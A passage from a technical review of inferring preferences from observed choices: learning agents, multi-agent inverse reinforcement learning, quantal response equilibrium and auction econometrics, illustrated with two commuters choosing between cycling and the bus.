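| Period | Change in importance | Event that might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| 2000s | Creatinine and INR rise from among the least important features | In 2002 the network introduces MELD, a severity score that relies heavily on both |
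| End of the 2000s | Both fall | More patients get priority through exceptions, for conditions such as liver cancer that the score doesn't reflect |
| From 2008 | Bilirubin rises | Patients become sicker overall, which may make bilirubin matter more |
| From 2015 | Creatinine and INR rise again | The network caps the priority given through exceptions |

The method had no information about these events, so the match is good evidence that it detects real changes in who received livers. The match is much weaker evidence that doctors were learning. A doctor who follows a new scoring rule will choose different patients even if her views about who benefits haven't changed. The second version would show the same rise in either case, because it doesn't model how beliefs change. It also treats thousands of decisions by many doctors as one agent's, so some of the change may come from new doctors replacing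 old ones.

The explanation for bilirubin is the least convincing. Bilirubin was part of the score from the start, so its importance should have risen in 2002 if doctors were following the score. Hüyük and colleagues suggest that its smaller weight in the score hid its importance until patients became sicker. But they also warn that analysts should state a hypothesis before running the method, rather than look for trends and then explain them, and they don't claim to have found anyone's real intentions.

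### Tests with known answers

To measure accuracy, Hüyük and colleagues simulated agents allocating 500 livers among real patients. They set the true weights using a regression on how long transplant recipients had survived. The errors below are the summed differences between the estimated and actual average weights in the agent's belief.

| Simulated agent | Assuming a fixed, known reward | With Bayesian updating | With a random walk |
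|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the true weights throughout | 0.252 | 0.120 | 0.201 |
| Learns by Bayesian updating | 0.206 | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| Learns everything at once, halfway through | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.150 |
| Improves steadily | 0.165 | 0.153 | 0.134 |
| Improves, then forgets | 0.154 | 0.147 | 0.140 |

Each version does best on the agents that suit it. For the agent that learns everything at once, the error from Bayesian updating is only slightly lower than the 0.238 from a guess that gives every feature equal weight. Hüyük and colleagues also gave the Bayesian version the consistency parameter that the simulated agents used, an advantage no real observer has.

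Dividing the record into five or ten periods and fitting a separate reward to each gave worse results than assuming a fixed reward, for every agent in the table. Each period has too few decisions, and separate fits don't use the similarity between beliefs in neighbouring periods. In another simulation, where a MELD-like policy was introduced abruptly and later withdrawn, a method that searches for the best places to divide the record did about as well as the random walk, with errors of 0.310 and 0.308.

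The Bayesian version also estimates what the agent would pursue if fully informed. Its error was 0.149 for the agent that learns by Bayesian updating, compared with 0.224 for the fixed-reward method. For the agent that forgets, the two errors were almost the same (0.246 and 0.251), which makes sense because that agent's later choices move away from the truth. Jacq and colleagues' method did about as well as the fixed-reward method. In a setting where choices don't affect later options, Jacq and colleagues' method amounts to assuming that the agent becomes less random over time.

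### What any learner must reveal

Hüyük's Bayesian version needs a detailed model of how the agent learns. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can recover under much weaker assumptions.

Their main model is a *no-regret learner*. A learner's regret after $T$ steps is the reward it has missed by not taking the best action every time:

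$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[R(a^*) - R(a_t)\big]$$

Here $R$ is the true reward, $a^*$ is the best action and $a_t$ is the action taken at step $t$. A no-regret learner keeps this total below some $f(T)$ that grows more slowly than $T$, so its average loss per step shrinks to zero. If $f(T)$ is $\sqrt{T}$, for example, the average loss is at most 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000.

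To find the best action, the observer only has to copy the learner. Each day he predicts a reward of 1 for whatever the learner did the day before and 0 for everything else. Anyone acting on his predictions would repeat the learner's choices one day late, so from the second day on they would lose exactly what the learner lost a day earlier, at most $f(T)$ in total. The observer has to guess on the first day, which adds a loss of at most 1 if rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the total error is at most $1 + f(T)$. If a bike ride is worth 1 and a bus trip 0.5, and Ana takes the bus on ten days before settling on cycling, she loses a total of 5 and the observer at most 6, however long he watches.

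With several states, the observer copies the learner's last action in each state, and the bound becomes the number of states plus $f(T)$. In either case, the observer matches the learner's progress without needing to know how it learns.

The observer can't recover the reward itself in this way. Suppose Ana cycles every day from the start, and cycling is worth 1. She has no regret whether the bus is worth 0 or 0.9. The observer sees the same record in both cases, so he must give the same estimates for the bus. Each day, his errors in the two cases add up to at least 0.9. His total error is then at least $0.45\,T$ in one of the cases, so his average error does not shrink to zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general result with a different pair of rewards, one of which makes all actions equally good. They note that any reward that ranks the chosen action highest would fit.

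The theorem shows only that the no-regret property doesn't guarantee the observer more information, but some no-regret learners do reveal more. If he knew that Ana keeps testing a close rival for longer than a poor one, he could infer something about the difference from the number of bus trips she took early on. In this respect the best learner is the least informative, while someone who plays win-stay, lose-shift never stops making mistakes and reveals both success rates.

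The other model is a softmax learner, who applies the softmax rule to estimates that approach the true rewards. An observer can therefore still infer from her choices how far apart the rewards are, even once she is fully informed. With $\beta = 1$, Ana would end up cycling on 73% of days if the rewards were (1, 0), but on only 52% if they were (1, 0.9).

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer can recover these rewards from how often she has taken each action so far, if he knows $\beta$ and fixes the sum of the rewards. With probability at least $1 - \epsilon$, and once she has tried every action, his error for any action at step $t$ is at most

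$$\frac{1}{\kappa_t}\left[\frac{2}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{2\log\big(2|A|(T-1)/\epsilon\big)}{t-1}} + \frac{f(t-1)}{t-1}\right]$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of actions, and $f$ now bounds the total error in the learner's own estimates. The first term comes from estimating probabilities by counting, and the second from the time she spent learning. Both shrink as the record grows. The factor $\kappa_t$ is the smallest probability of any action under either the observed frequencies or the final probabilities.

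The guarantee is weak for the amount of data one person can provide. If Ana takes the bus on 10% of days, then after 1,000 days the first term alone allows an error of 3.0 at 95% confidence. Her rewards, constrained to sum to zero, are only 1.10 and −1.10. The real error would probably be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. The method also counts her early days as heavily as her recent ones, so it at first makes the same mistake as the observer who pooled both seasons, and corrects it only as more autumn-like days accumulate.

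| What the observer tries to recover | No-regret learner | Softmax learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Proved possible | Conjectured |
| The softmax probabilities that the true reward implies | Proved impossible | Conjectured |
| The reward itself | Proved impossible | Proved possible, up to a constant |

The two conjectures concern the softmax learner's choice probabilities, one for single choices and one for sequences. The first is that some method keeps the total divergence from the right probabilities below a multiple of $\beta\sqrt{|A|\,T}$. A proof would also settle the question of the best action.

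For single choices, part of this already follows from the result about rewards. If every estimated reward is within $\delta$ of the true one, the action with the highest estimated reward is at most $2\delta$ worse than the best action. A proof of the conjecture would add a guarantee that doesn't weaken when some actions are rare and also covers the days before Ana has tried every action.

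## When each agent's best choice depends on the others

Ana may have learned nothing new since spring and still have more reason to cycle, because her colleague Ben, who uses the same road, has started cycling more often. Suppose she enjoys his company but has to choose each morning before she knows whether he will ride. If $q$ is the probability that Ben cycles and $\beta = 1$, her log-odds of cycling are

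$$\log\frac{P(\text{cycle})}{P(\text{bus})} = a + bq$$

Here $a$ is how much more Ana likes cycling alone than taking the bus, and $b$ is how much Ben's company adds. If $q$ rose from 0.2 in spring to 0.8 in autumn, $a = -0.19$ and $b = 2.99$ give cycling rates of 60% and 90%. On this account, Ana's tastes never changed. She slightly prefers the bus to cycling alone, and would cycle on 45% of days if Ben never did.

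This calculation attributes the whole rise to Ben. If Ana's taste for cycling may also have changed, the observer has two equations and three unknowns. For example, Ben's company might be worth only 1 to her, and the value of cycling alone might have risen by 1.19.

What Ana knows when she chooses also matters. If Ben texted her his plans every morning before she left, she could produce the same two figures only by cycling on every day he cycled and on half the days he took the bus. An observer could use a daily record of both commuters to check whether she knows his plans. If she doesn't, then within a season she should be no more likely to cycle on his cycling days than on his bus days, provided nothing else, such as the weather, affects them both.

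### Other people as part of the surroundings

A method built for one agent has to treat Ben as part of the environment. Tossou and Dimitrakakis treat unknown opponents in games this way in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (2013). They assume that the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's own action, so the opponent's behaviour becomes part of how the environment responds. This causes no problems in blackjack, one of their tests, because the dealer follows a fixed rule. It would also cause few problems with Ana, as long as the observer watched her for a single season and made no predictions beyond it.

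When Ben adapts, an observer who ignores him infers changes in Ana's tastes even though they stay the same. The observer infers that cycling is worth 0.41 more to her than the bus in spring and 2.20 more in autumn. If Ben then moves away and her cycling drops to 45%, the observer infers that she now prefers the bus.

*MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in animals. An animal that approaches a shared resource may want the resource or be responding to what it expects the others to do. Methods that treat each animal as an isolated decision-maker have difficulty telling these apart.

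The observer could correct his view of Ana by recording how often Ben cycles, but he still could not predict how the two of them would respond to a change that affects both. Suppose a higher bus fare adds 0.5 to each person's log-odds of cycling in spring. If Ben's behaviour stayed fixed, Ana's share would rise from 60% to 71%. But the fare also raises Ben's share from 20% to 29%, which brings Ana's to 76%, and Ben may then cycle more because Ana does. To predict where their shares settle, the observer needs a model of Ben's preferences too.

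### Markov games and Nash equilibrium

A *Markov game* extends the Markov decision process to several agents. Each agent has its own actions, policy and reward function. The rewards and transition probabilities depend on the *joint action*, the combination of actions the agents take at that step. Ana's reward for cycling can therefore depend on whether Ben cycles.

"The best policy" no longer has a meaning on its own, since what is best for Ana depends on Ben. The usual replacement is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. If $\pi^i$ is agent $i$'s policy and $\pi^{-i}$ stands for everyone else's, then for every agent, every state $s$ and every alternative policy $\tilde\pi^i$,

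$$V^i_{\pi^i,\,\pi^{-i}}(s) \;\ge\; V^i_{\tilde\pi^i,\,\pi^{-i}}(s)$$

where $V^i$ is the agent's expected total of discounted rewards.

Suppose Ana and Ben now both cycle every day, and the observer assumes that this is a Nash equilibrium. At least three quite different games would explain it. The table gives Ana's rewards, and Ben's are the same with the roles swapped.

| Game | Both cycle | Ana cycles, Ben takes the bus | Ana takes the bus, Ben cycles | Both take the bus |
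|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exercise | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Desk | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The company game is a coordination game. Cycling is worthwhile only if the other person cycles too, so both taking the bus every day would also be an equilibrium. In the exercise game, cycling is better whatever the other person does. In the desk game, cyclists get to work before the bus does, and whoever arrives first takes the better desk. Both people would rather take the bus and arrive together, but if they planned to do that, each would gain by cycling instead, so they both cycle.

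If Ben's bike is stolen and he has to take the bus, Ana switches to the bus in the company game but keeps cycling in the other two. If they can make a binding agreement, they both take the bus in the desk game and keep cycling in the other two. An observer who had wrongly concluded that they were playing the exercise game would see Ana switch to the bus after Ben and infer that her taste had changed.

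### What a single equilibrium leaves open

With several agents, the feasible reward set contains every combination of reward functions, one per agent, under which the observed policies form an equilibrium. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025; revised from a 2024 paper) shows that observing one equilibrium does little to narrow this set.

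Their example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can only catch together, and a hare, which each can catch alone. The observer sees both hunt the stag. He learns that neither would gain by switching to the hare while the other hunts the stag, but nothing about what either would get if the other hunted hares. Freihaut and Ramponi give two tables of rewards that fit. In one, the stag is the better choice whatever the other hunter does. In the other, there are equilibria in which one hunts the stag and the other the hare, which the original game does not have. Neither table keeps the original game's second equilibrium, in which both hunt hares. (The paper's general formula for feasible rewards would rule out both tables, but it is too strict, because the equilibrium condition places no limit on these entries.)

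The gap grows with the number of people. If six colleagues each choose between cycling and the bus, Ana's reward function has 64 entries, one for each combination of choices. An observer who sees all six cycle every day learns how two of those entries compare but learns nothing about the other 62.

Many rewards are also consistent with a single agent's behaviour, but all of that agent's optimal policies are worth the same to it. Equilibria can differ in value. In the company game, Ana and Ben each get 3 if both cycle and 1 if both take the bus. Freihaut and Ramponi therefore propose that a feasible reward should support *every* equilibrium of the original game. They acknowledge that computing even one equilibrium is intractable in general. A more basic problem is that the observer would need to know the equilibria that Ana and Ben never played.

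### Adding noise

Their remedy is to assume that both agents choose by the softmax rule, each responding to the other's actual choice frequencies. The result is a quantal response equilibrium. If Ana cycles with probability $\mu(\text{cycle})$ and Ben chooses option $y$ with probability $\nu(y)$, then in a one-off choice

$$\log\frac{\mu(\text{cycle})}{\mu(\text{bus})} = \beta\sum_{y}\nu(y)\,\big[R(\text{cycle},y) - R(\text{bus},y)\big]$$

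where $R$ is Ana's reward for each combination. The formula $a + bq$ is this equation with $\beta = 1$. Every combination of choices now occurs sometimes, so every entry in the reward table has some influence on behaviour.

For the stag hunt, Freihaut and Ramponi consider two hunters with the same reward table but different consistency parameters, 0.5 and 1. The first hunts the stag 78% of the time and the second 89%. From these figures, the observer can set up two equations and work out that switching from hare to stag is worth about 3 if the other hunter hunts the stag, and about −1 if the other hunts hares. This rules out the misleading tables. But the observer has to know both consistency parameters and that the hunters want the same things. If the hunters were equally consistent and behaved alike, the two equations would be identical and could not determine both values.

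Ana's behaviour alone gives one equation per season. In spring the equation is $a + 0.2b = 0.41$, so she could love company or be indifferent to it. Freihaut and Ramponi reach the same conclusion for Markov games in general. Behaviour can reveal an agent's average reward for each action, weighted by how often the other agents choose each of theirs, but not the reward for each combination of actions.

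They identify the reward up to a constant by assuming that the game is zero-sum, so that one player's gain is the other's loss, and that each reward is the sum of a part that depends on one player's action and a part that depends on the other's. In Ana's case, the second assumption would rule out the effect in question, because Ben's choice would add the same amount to her reward whether she cycles or not, and so give her no reason to cycle more when he does.

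*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a less restrictive condition for zero-sum games. It describes the payoffs using $d$ features with unknown weights. If the players have $m$ and $n$ options, their choice frequencies supply $m + n - 2$ equations. The weights are unique exactly when $d$ of these equations are independent. With ten options each, there are 100 payoffs but only 18 equations, so the observer can learn at most 18 weights and has to choose the features. If the condition fails, the paper's method returns a set of possible weights.

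Liao and colleagues also assume that the noise level is known. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) tries to infer it together with the rewards, which raises the same scale problem that Ana's $\beta$ raised when she was the only agent.

### When is the noisy equilibrium unique?

Freihaut and Ramponi say that adding noise guarantees a single equilibrium, so the observer doesn't have to work out which one the agents chose. They rely on *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (2021), but its result covers competitive games in which every agent explores, which means sometimes picking options that look worse. In one of the paper's simulations, only some of the seven agents explored, and there was still more than one possible outcome.

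The guarantee does not cover coordination games such as the stag hunt. *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games* (2024) describes learning that can converge to different quantal response equilibria. If both hunters in Freihaut and Ramponi's example had a consistency parameter of 5, they could settle into hunting the stag almost always or almost never. At 0.5 and 1, their choices are noisy enough that there is only one equilibrium. A unique equilibrium is therefore least assured when people mainly want to do what others do, as Ana may.

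### How much data?

Freihaut and Ramponi also give the first bounds on how many samples an observer of several agents needs. For a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises, the number is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2\,|S|\,\prod_i |A^i|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\epsilon^2}$$

ignoring logarithms. $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $|S|$ is the number of states and $|A^i|$ is the number of actions open to agent $i$. The error $\epsilon$ measures how much any agent could gain by deviating from the policies that the recovered rewards recommend. Halving it takes four times as much data. Multiplying the numbers of actions is more expensive, because ten commuters with two options each have 1,024 joint actions, compared with four for Ana and Ben.

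For two agents who choose by softmax, the bound has a further factor of $1/\Delta^4$, where $\Delta$ is the probability of the rarest action. In spring the rarest action is Ben cycling, with probability 20%, so the factor is 625. In autumn it is Ana taking the bus, with probability 10%, so the factor is 10,000. Noise in the agents' choices makes their rewards easier to determine, but it has to be substantial, or the observer will wait a very long time for the informative choices.

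These are upper bounds, so an observer might need much less. But they assume that the observer can try any joint action in any state and see what happens next, which nobody could do with real commuters.

### Methods that assume equilibrium

The earliest of the main methods was designed to predict behaviour without first working out what the players want. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013), in *Computational Rationalization*, extended work they had published in 2011. They describe each outcome by measurable features, such as a driver's travel time and the number of junctions on the route, and assume that all the players weigh these features in the same unknown way. A player's regret is what she could have gained by changing her own action, given what the others did. The method predicts the most random behaviour that has no more regret than the observed behaviour, whatever the weights are. It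 assumes that players prefer outcomes with less regret, but they don't have to be in exact equilibrium. It also allows for coordination through a shared signal, such as a traffic light.

Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) extended maximum entropy IRL to several agents with an adversarial method. One part of the program adjusts the rewards to distinguish real behaviour from imitations, while another trains policies on those rewards to produce better imitations. Freihaut and Ramponi point out that this recovers a single reward function per agent and does not describe the others that would fit. The method also needs a simulator to train the policies in. According to Freihaut and Ramponi, *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas et al., 2024) avoids some of the difficulty by assuming access to samples of the rewards themselves. An observer with only Ana's record of rides does not have those samples.

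Zhang and colleagues' method, MA-UITD, uses a fixed set of recordings. For each agent, it estimates the long-run consequences of each action, averaged over what the others usually do in that state. It then finds rewards under which the observed actions score higher than the alternatives. In principle, the averaging could use any belief about the others, so the agents need not be in equilibrium. In practice, the method assumes that each agent predicts the others correctly and chooses by softmax, which amounts to a quantal response equilibrium.

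They tested MA-UITD on a game in which two players can each collect private gems worth 1, or together collect a purple gem worth 6. Half of the recordings showed players cooperating and half showed them competing. The expert players earned 3.58 on average. Policies learned by MA-UITD earned 2.95, and those from a 2025 method called MAMQL earned 2.59. Policies from Yu and colleagues' adversarial method earned 0.52, because that method learned only the competitive behaviour. When players could move freely instead of choosing among nine directions, the correlation between the rewards MA-UITD inferred and the true ones ranged from 0.83 in a cooperative game to 0.34 for the adversary in a pushing game.

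Zhang and colleagues then applied the method to pairs of mice that got a reward only if both went to the same zone. In each pair, one mouse had come to lead and the other to follow. The leader's inferred reward depended mainly on its own location, while the follower's depended mainly on how close it was to the leader. Leaders and followers differed significantly in how much they valued being close at the short distance tested ($P = 0.026$), though there were only five pairs.

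The follower may not have wanted company. Zhang and colleagues modelled the mouse's reward as a sum of three parts, which depended on its own position, its partner's position and the distance between them. No such sum can fully express "both of us in the same zone", which is what the experiment rewarded. A follower that stayed near its partner only to get the experiment's reward could therefore look like one that enjoyed being close. Ana might likewise ride with Ben because he knows a quicker route.

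*DIML* (2026) infers the rules of the game, in the form of a shared mechanism that turns everyone's actions into payoffs, instead of each player's private rewards. This would suit the desk game if the observer knew how much each player cared about a good desk, but not how the office allocated desks.

### Changing the partner or the game

Watching more mornings of the same kind makes the observer's equations more precise but doesn't add new ones. In Liao and colleagues' setting, the squared error in the estimated payoffs falls in proportion to the number of rounds observed, but only if the equations were already sufficient to determine the payoffs. The observer gets a new equation only by seeing Ana respond to something different.

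A change in Ben's behaviour is the most useful kind of change to observe, provided that it doesn't affect Ana's other reasons. If he goes on holiday for a month in autumn, the company account predicts that she will cycle on 45% of days, while an account based on a new taste for cycling predicts 90%. A month in which he cycles half the time would test the formula itself. Using the values of $a$ and $b$ that the observer has already found from two seasons, the formula predicts that Ana will cycle on 79% of days. If she doesn't, her taste has changed or the formula is wrong.

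Good weather would be a poor source of variation, because it gives both of them a reason to cycle. An observer who ignored the weather would mistake the effect of the sunshine for the effect of having Ben's company. The closure of a works entrance on Ben's bus route but not on Ana's would be much better.

The observer can find out whether Ana wants company in general or Ben's in particular by varying who rides with her. If she cycles just as often when a third colleague, Carla, rides instead of Ben, she probably wants company in general. If every combination of colleagues may have its own value to Ana, there are soon too many combinations to test as colleagues are added. The observer might therefore assume that only the number of riders matters, and check that assumption on combinations he hasn't yet used.

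Changing the game works in a similar way. In the desk game, a prize for whoever arrives first would give people another reason to race, while reserving everyone a desk would remove the original reason. Waugh and colleagues describe outcomes by their features, so the same weights apply to games with different outcomes and the observer can combine evidence from them. They applied their method to hotel chains deciding whether to enter markets in Texas, to study the effects of different regulation. The weights carry over only if the features include whatever the players care about. If travel time and cost are the only features, the observer can't learn by varying the bus timetable that Ana rides because she enjoys the company.

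All of these comparisons also require that Ana and Ben have settled into the new situation before the observer starts counting. If Ben comes back from holiday and Ana takes three weeks to notice, an observer who assumes equilibrium will interpret those weeks as a loss of interest in cycling with him.

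## Inference from imperfect agents that share an environment

Ana's decision to ride depends on what she expects Ben to do, which the observer can't see and which may be wrong. Suppose Ben's share of cycling days rises from 20% in spring to 80% in autumn, as before, but Ana thinks it has gone from 40% to 60%. Her own shares of 60% and 90% then imply that Ben's company is worth 8.96 to her, three times the 2.99 that the observer calculated from Ben's real figures. They also imply that cycling alone is worth 3.18 less to her than the bus, whereas the observer had thought the two almost equal.

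Ben also makes mistakes and has his own expectations of Ana, so each one's errors change the behaviour the other has to predict. The observer makes errors too. Freihaut and Ramponi's bound on the error in an inferred reward adds any mistake about the other agent's policy to a total, then divides that total by the product of the true and estimated probabilities of the other agent's action. If both probabilities are about 20%, as for Ben's rides in spring, this division makes the bound 25 times larger.

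### Noise that everyone expects

The usual way to handle all these errors together is to assume a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose imperfectly but know exactly how often everyone else chooses each option. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, defined it as a fixed point, a set of choice probabilities that stays the same when every player responds to it using a noisy rule such as softmax.

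Small errors can then add up to behaviour that is far from a Nash equilibrium. In one version of the traveller's dilemma, two people each claim a sum between €80 and €200. Both receive the lower claim, and whoever claimed more also pays the other €5. If both plan to claim €200, either could claim €199 instead and end up with €204. The other would then do better with €198, and this continues until both claim €80, which is the only Nash equilibrium. But if you expect the other person to claim too much by mistake, a higher claim becomes more attractive to you, which makes a higher claim more attractive to them. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, note that in some versions of the game nearly all claims in the noisy equilibrium are near the top of the range. An observer who assumed a Nash equilibrium might conclude that such players cared about each other's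 winnings.

### The same tastes, different equilibria

Suppose Ana and Ben have the same tastes. For each of them, cycling alone is worth 3 less than the bus, and company adds 6. With $\beta = 1$, an equilibrium in which both cycle with probability $p$ has to satisfy

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,3-6p}}$$

This equation has three solutions, near 0.07, 0.50 and 0.93. The middle one is a tipping point. If each expects the other to cycle on 40% of days, each will cycle on 35%. Once they have noticed that, they will cycle on 29%, then 23%, and eventually about 7%. If each starts by expecting 60%, the same process takes them up to about 93%.

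A week of free breakfasts for cyclists could therefore raise Ana's and Ben's chances of cycling from 7% to 93% each, and they would go on cycling after the breakfasts stopped, even though neither's tastes had changed. An observer who ignored the effect of company would see Ana's log-odds rise from −2.58 to 2.58 and infer that she had come to like cycling much more. He might check this by restoring the earlier circumstances, as suggested for a suspected change of taste. But Ana would still cycle without the breakfasts, which would seem to confirm his mistaken inference. To test her tastes properly, he would also have to restore Ben's earlier behaviour.

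Ana's real figures could arise in a similar way. If her values stay at −0.19 for cycling alone and 2.99 for company, and Ben's are −6.93 and 9.24, the pair can settle with Ana at 90% and Ben at 80%, or with Ana at 58% and Ben at 17%. A season of 60 days is too short to tell 58% from 60%, so fixed tastes can explain the rise in both people's cycling. But this requires Ben to dislike cycling alone intensely and to value Ana's company three times as much as she values his.

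As in the stag hunt, the noise must be large enough to make the equilibrium unique. If we multiply the log-odds in the symmetric example by $\beta$, the right-hand side of the equation has a slope of at most $6\beta/4$ in $p$. When $\beta$ is two thirds or less, this slope never exceeds 1, so the two sides can be equal only once. *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (2026) studies conditions of this kind for larger systems.

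McKelvey and Palfrey show that if we start with completely random choice and raise $\beta$ steadily, the equilibrium in almost every game follows a path to one particular Nash equilibrium. This selects an equilibrium without removing the others, so it doesn't establish uniqueness. For example, if cycling alone were worth 2.9 less than the bus instead of 3, the path would lead to both people cycling. But at $\beta = 1$, two colleagues who had never cycled could still each remain at about an 8% chance of cycling.

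If Ana's expectations are right, an observer who knows how often Ben cycles can use the same formula for her in any of these equilibria. Having several equilibria is more of a problem for predicting the effect of a new fare, because the effect depends on which equilibrium Ana and Ben are in and whether the change pushes them past a tipping point.

### What a good fit proves

Quantal response equilibrium often fits laboratory behaviour much better than Nash equilibrium does. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) concluded that this fit proves nothing without strong assumptions about the noise. In any game with finitely many options, any behaviour that gives every option some chance of being chosen is an equilibrium under some distribution of random shocks. This remains true if the shocks must average zero and be independent across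 options, or if every option's shock must have the same distribution.

Goeree and colleagues give a simple construction for one person with two options. Suppose cycling is worth 1 to Ana on average and the bus is worth 2, but we want a model in which she cycles on 90% of days. We keep the value of the bus constant and add a shock to the value of cycling of +2 on 90% of days and −18 on the rest, which averages zero. On the days with the +2 shock, cycling is worth 3, so she cycles even though the bus is better on average.

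We could find such shocks for any pair of average values. The observer therefore can't learn anything about unknown payoffs from behaviour in a single game, however long the record, unless he restricts the shocks. Softmax is one such restriction. It can rule out most patterns of behaviour in games with many options, but Haile and colleagues warn that it may rule out little in a symmetric game where each player has two options, like Ana and Ben's.

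Researchers often weaken the restriction further by estimating a new consistency parameter for each version of a game. Haile and colleagues cite Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), who found that one fixed noise distribution predicted behaviour poorly across different games. They also cite studies in which the best-fitting distribution changed as players gained experience. This makes it harder to compare Ana's choices in spring and autumn, because her noise distribution may have changed over six months of commuting.

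Goeree and colleagues were replying to an earlier draft of this argument. They set four conditions on how players respond to payoffs:

- Every option has some chance of being chosen.
- The probabilities change smoothly as payoffs change.
- Raising an option's expected payoff makes it more likely.
- Options with higher expected payoffs are more likely than those with lower ones.

These don't require softmax, but they can still rule out a lot. In the following game, each cell lists Row's payoff, then Column's.

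| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Up | 9, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row plays Down | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Suppose Row plays Up less than half the time. Then Left is better for Column, so Column should play it more than half the time. But Up is better for Row whenever Column plays Left more than one time in six, so Row should play Up more than half the time, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning limits Left to between one sixth and one half. Only a sixth of all possible pairs of probabilities meet the conditions, so an experiment could easily refute them. The conditions also imply that Row will play Up more often if we raise the 9, whereas the Nash equilibrium predicts no change in Row's behaviour. Players in laboratory experiments do respond to their own payoffs in this way.

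The last condition can fail for ordinary reasons. Suppose walking is worth 1 to Ana on average but varies a lot with her mood, while the bus is always worth about 2 and cycling about 3. If the variance for walking is 10, she walks on about 26% of days (Goeree and colleagues say about half) and almost never takes the bus, although the bus is better than walking on average. Goeree and colleagues know of no systematic evidence that people behave like this.

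Haile and colleagues prefer tests that compare behaviour across games. One such test assumes only that a player's noise stays the same when *someone else's* payoffs change. An experimenter could change Ben's payoffs, recalculate what each option is worth to Ana given his new behaviour, and check that she chooses an option more often when its advantage over the others has grown. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2019) develops a statistical test that doesn't assume softmax and applies it to laboratory data.

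In a laboratory, however, the experimenter usually sets the payoffs and so can compare them with behaviour. The observer of a real commute doesn't know the payoffs, and can infer them only by assuming that the conditions hold. On that assumption, he can conclude that cycling was better for Ana on average in both seasons. To conclude that its advantage grew, he must also assume that she responded to payoffs in the same way throughout, and even then he can't tell by how much it grew.

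### People who think a few steps ahead

People who have just met are unlikely to predict everyone's mistakes correctly. Level-k models instead assume that people think only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, a level-2 player responds to level-1 players, and so on.

The best-known example is a game in which everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. Random guesses average 50, so a level-1 player guesses 33 and a level-2 player guesses 22. In the Nash equilibrium, everyone guesses 0. In experiments Rosemarie Nagel published in 1995, many first guesses were close to 33 or 22, and very few were 0. An observer who assumed equilibrium play would think someone who guessed 33 wasn't trying to win.

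In the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer, Ho and Chong, each player responds to a mixture of players at all lower levels of reasoning. They found that an average of about one and a half steps of reasoning fitted data from many games. *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, by Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, connects this model with quantal response by letting players choose noisily and underestimate how strongly others respond to payoffs.

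Such an underestimate would distort what the observer infers from a fare rise. Suppose again that a higher bus fare adds 0.5 to both commuters' log-odds of cycling in spring, and that Ben's share rises from 20% to 29%. If Ana doesn't expect him to react, her share rises from 60% to 71%. An observer who assumes she foresaw Ben's reaction will attribute part of her increase to the extra company and conclude that the fare itself added only 0.23, less than half its real effect.

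Depth of reasoning seems less relevant once people have seen each other's behaviour for months. If Ana reasoned at level 1 and always thought Ben equally likely to cycle or take the bus, she would never respond to his actual habits, however often she met him on the road. Assuming that she learns his habits is more natural when the record of their behaviour is long.

### Values consistent with low regret

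Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, infer what players want without modelling what they expect each other to do. They assume that each player is a no-regret learner, like the single learners discussed earlier, except that the best single option in hindsight now depends on what the other players did. The observer therefore needs a record of the other players' behaviour.

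They applied the idea to auctions for advertising space next to search results. An advertiser offers a maximum price per click, and the auction charges the lowest bid that would have kept the ad in its position. The observer wants to know $v$, the value of a click to the advertiser. For each alternative bid $b'$, he uses the auction records to calculate how many more clicks it would have brought on average, $\Delta P(b')$, and how much more it would have cost, $\Delta C(b')$. The advertiser's average regret is at most $\epsilon$ if, for every $b'$,

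$$v\,\Delta P(b') - \Delta C(b') \le \epsilon$$

In a made-up case, an advertiser bids €1 all week and could have bid €0.50 or €2 instead.

| Bid | Clicks per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| €0.50 | 70 | €33 |
| €1.00 | 100 | €60 |
| €2.00 | 140 | €124 |

The highest bid would have brought 40 more clicks for €64, so if the advertiser has no regret, a click is worth at most €1.60. The lowest bid would have saved €27 and lost 30 clicks, so under the same condition a click is worth at least €0.90. If the observer allows an average regret of €4 a day, the range widens to between €0.77 and €1.70. Each alternative bid sets one linear limit on $v$ and $\epsilon$, so the pairs that satisfy all the limits form a convex set, which is easy to compute. Nekipelov and colleagues call it the rationalizable set. For a single estimate, they choose the value that gives the smallest regret as a share of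 what the best fixed bid would have earned.

Nekipelov and colleagues used a week of data from nine accounts on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, whose owners changed their bids often, probably with algorithms. In each account, the bids for almost 30% of the listings fitted some value per click with practically no regret. For the other listings, the smallest possible regret was spread fairly evenly up to about 40%, which the researchers take as a sign that the algorithms were still learning. Advertisers typically bid around 60% of the inferred value of a click.

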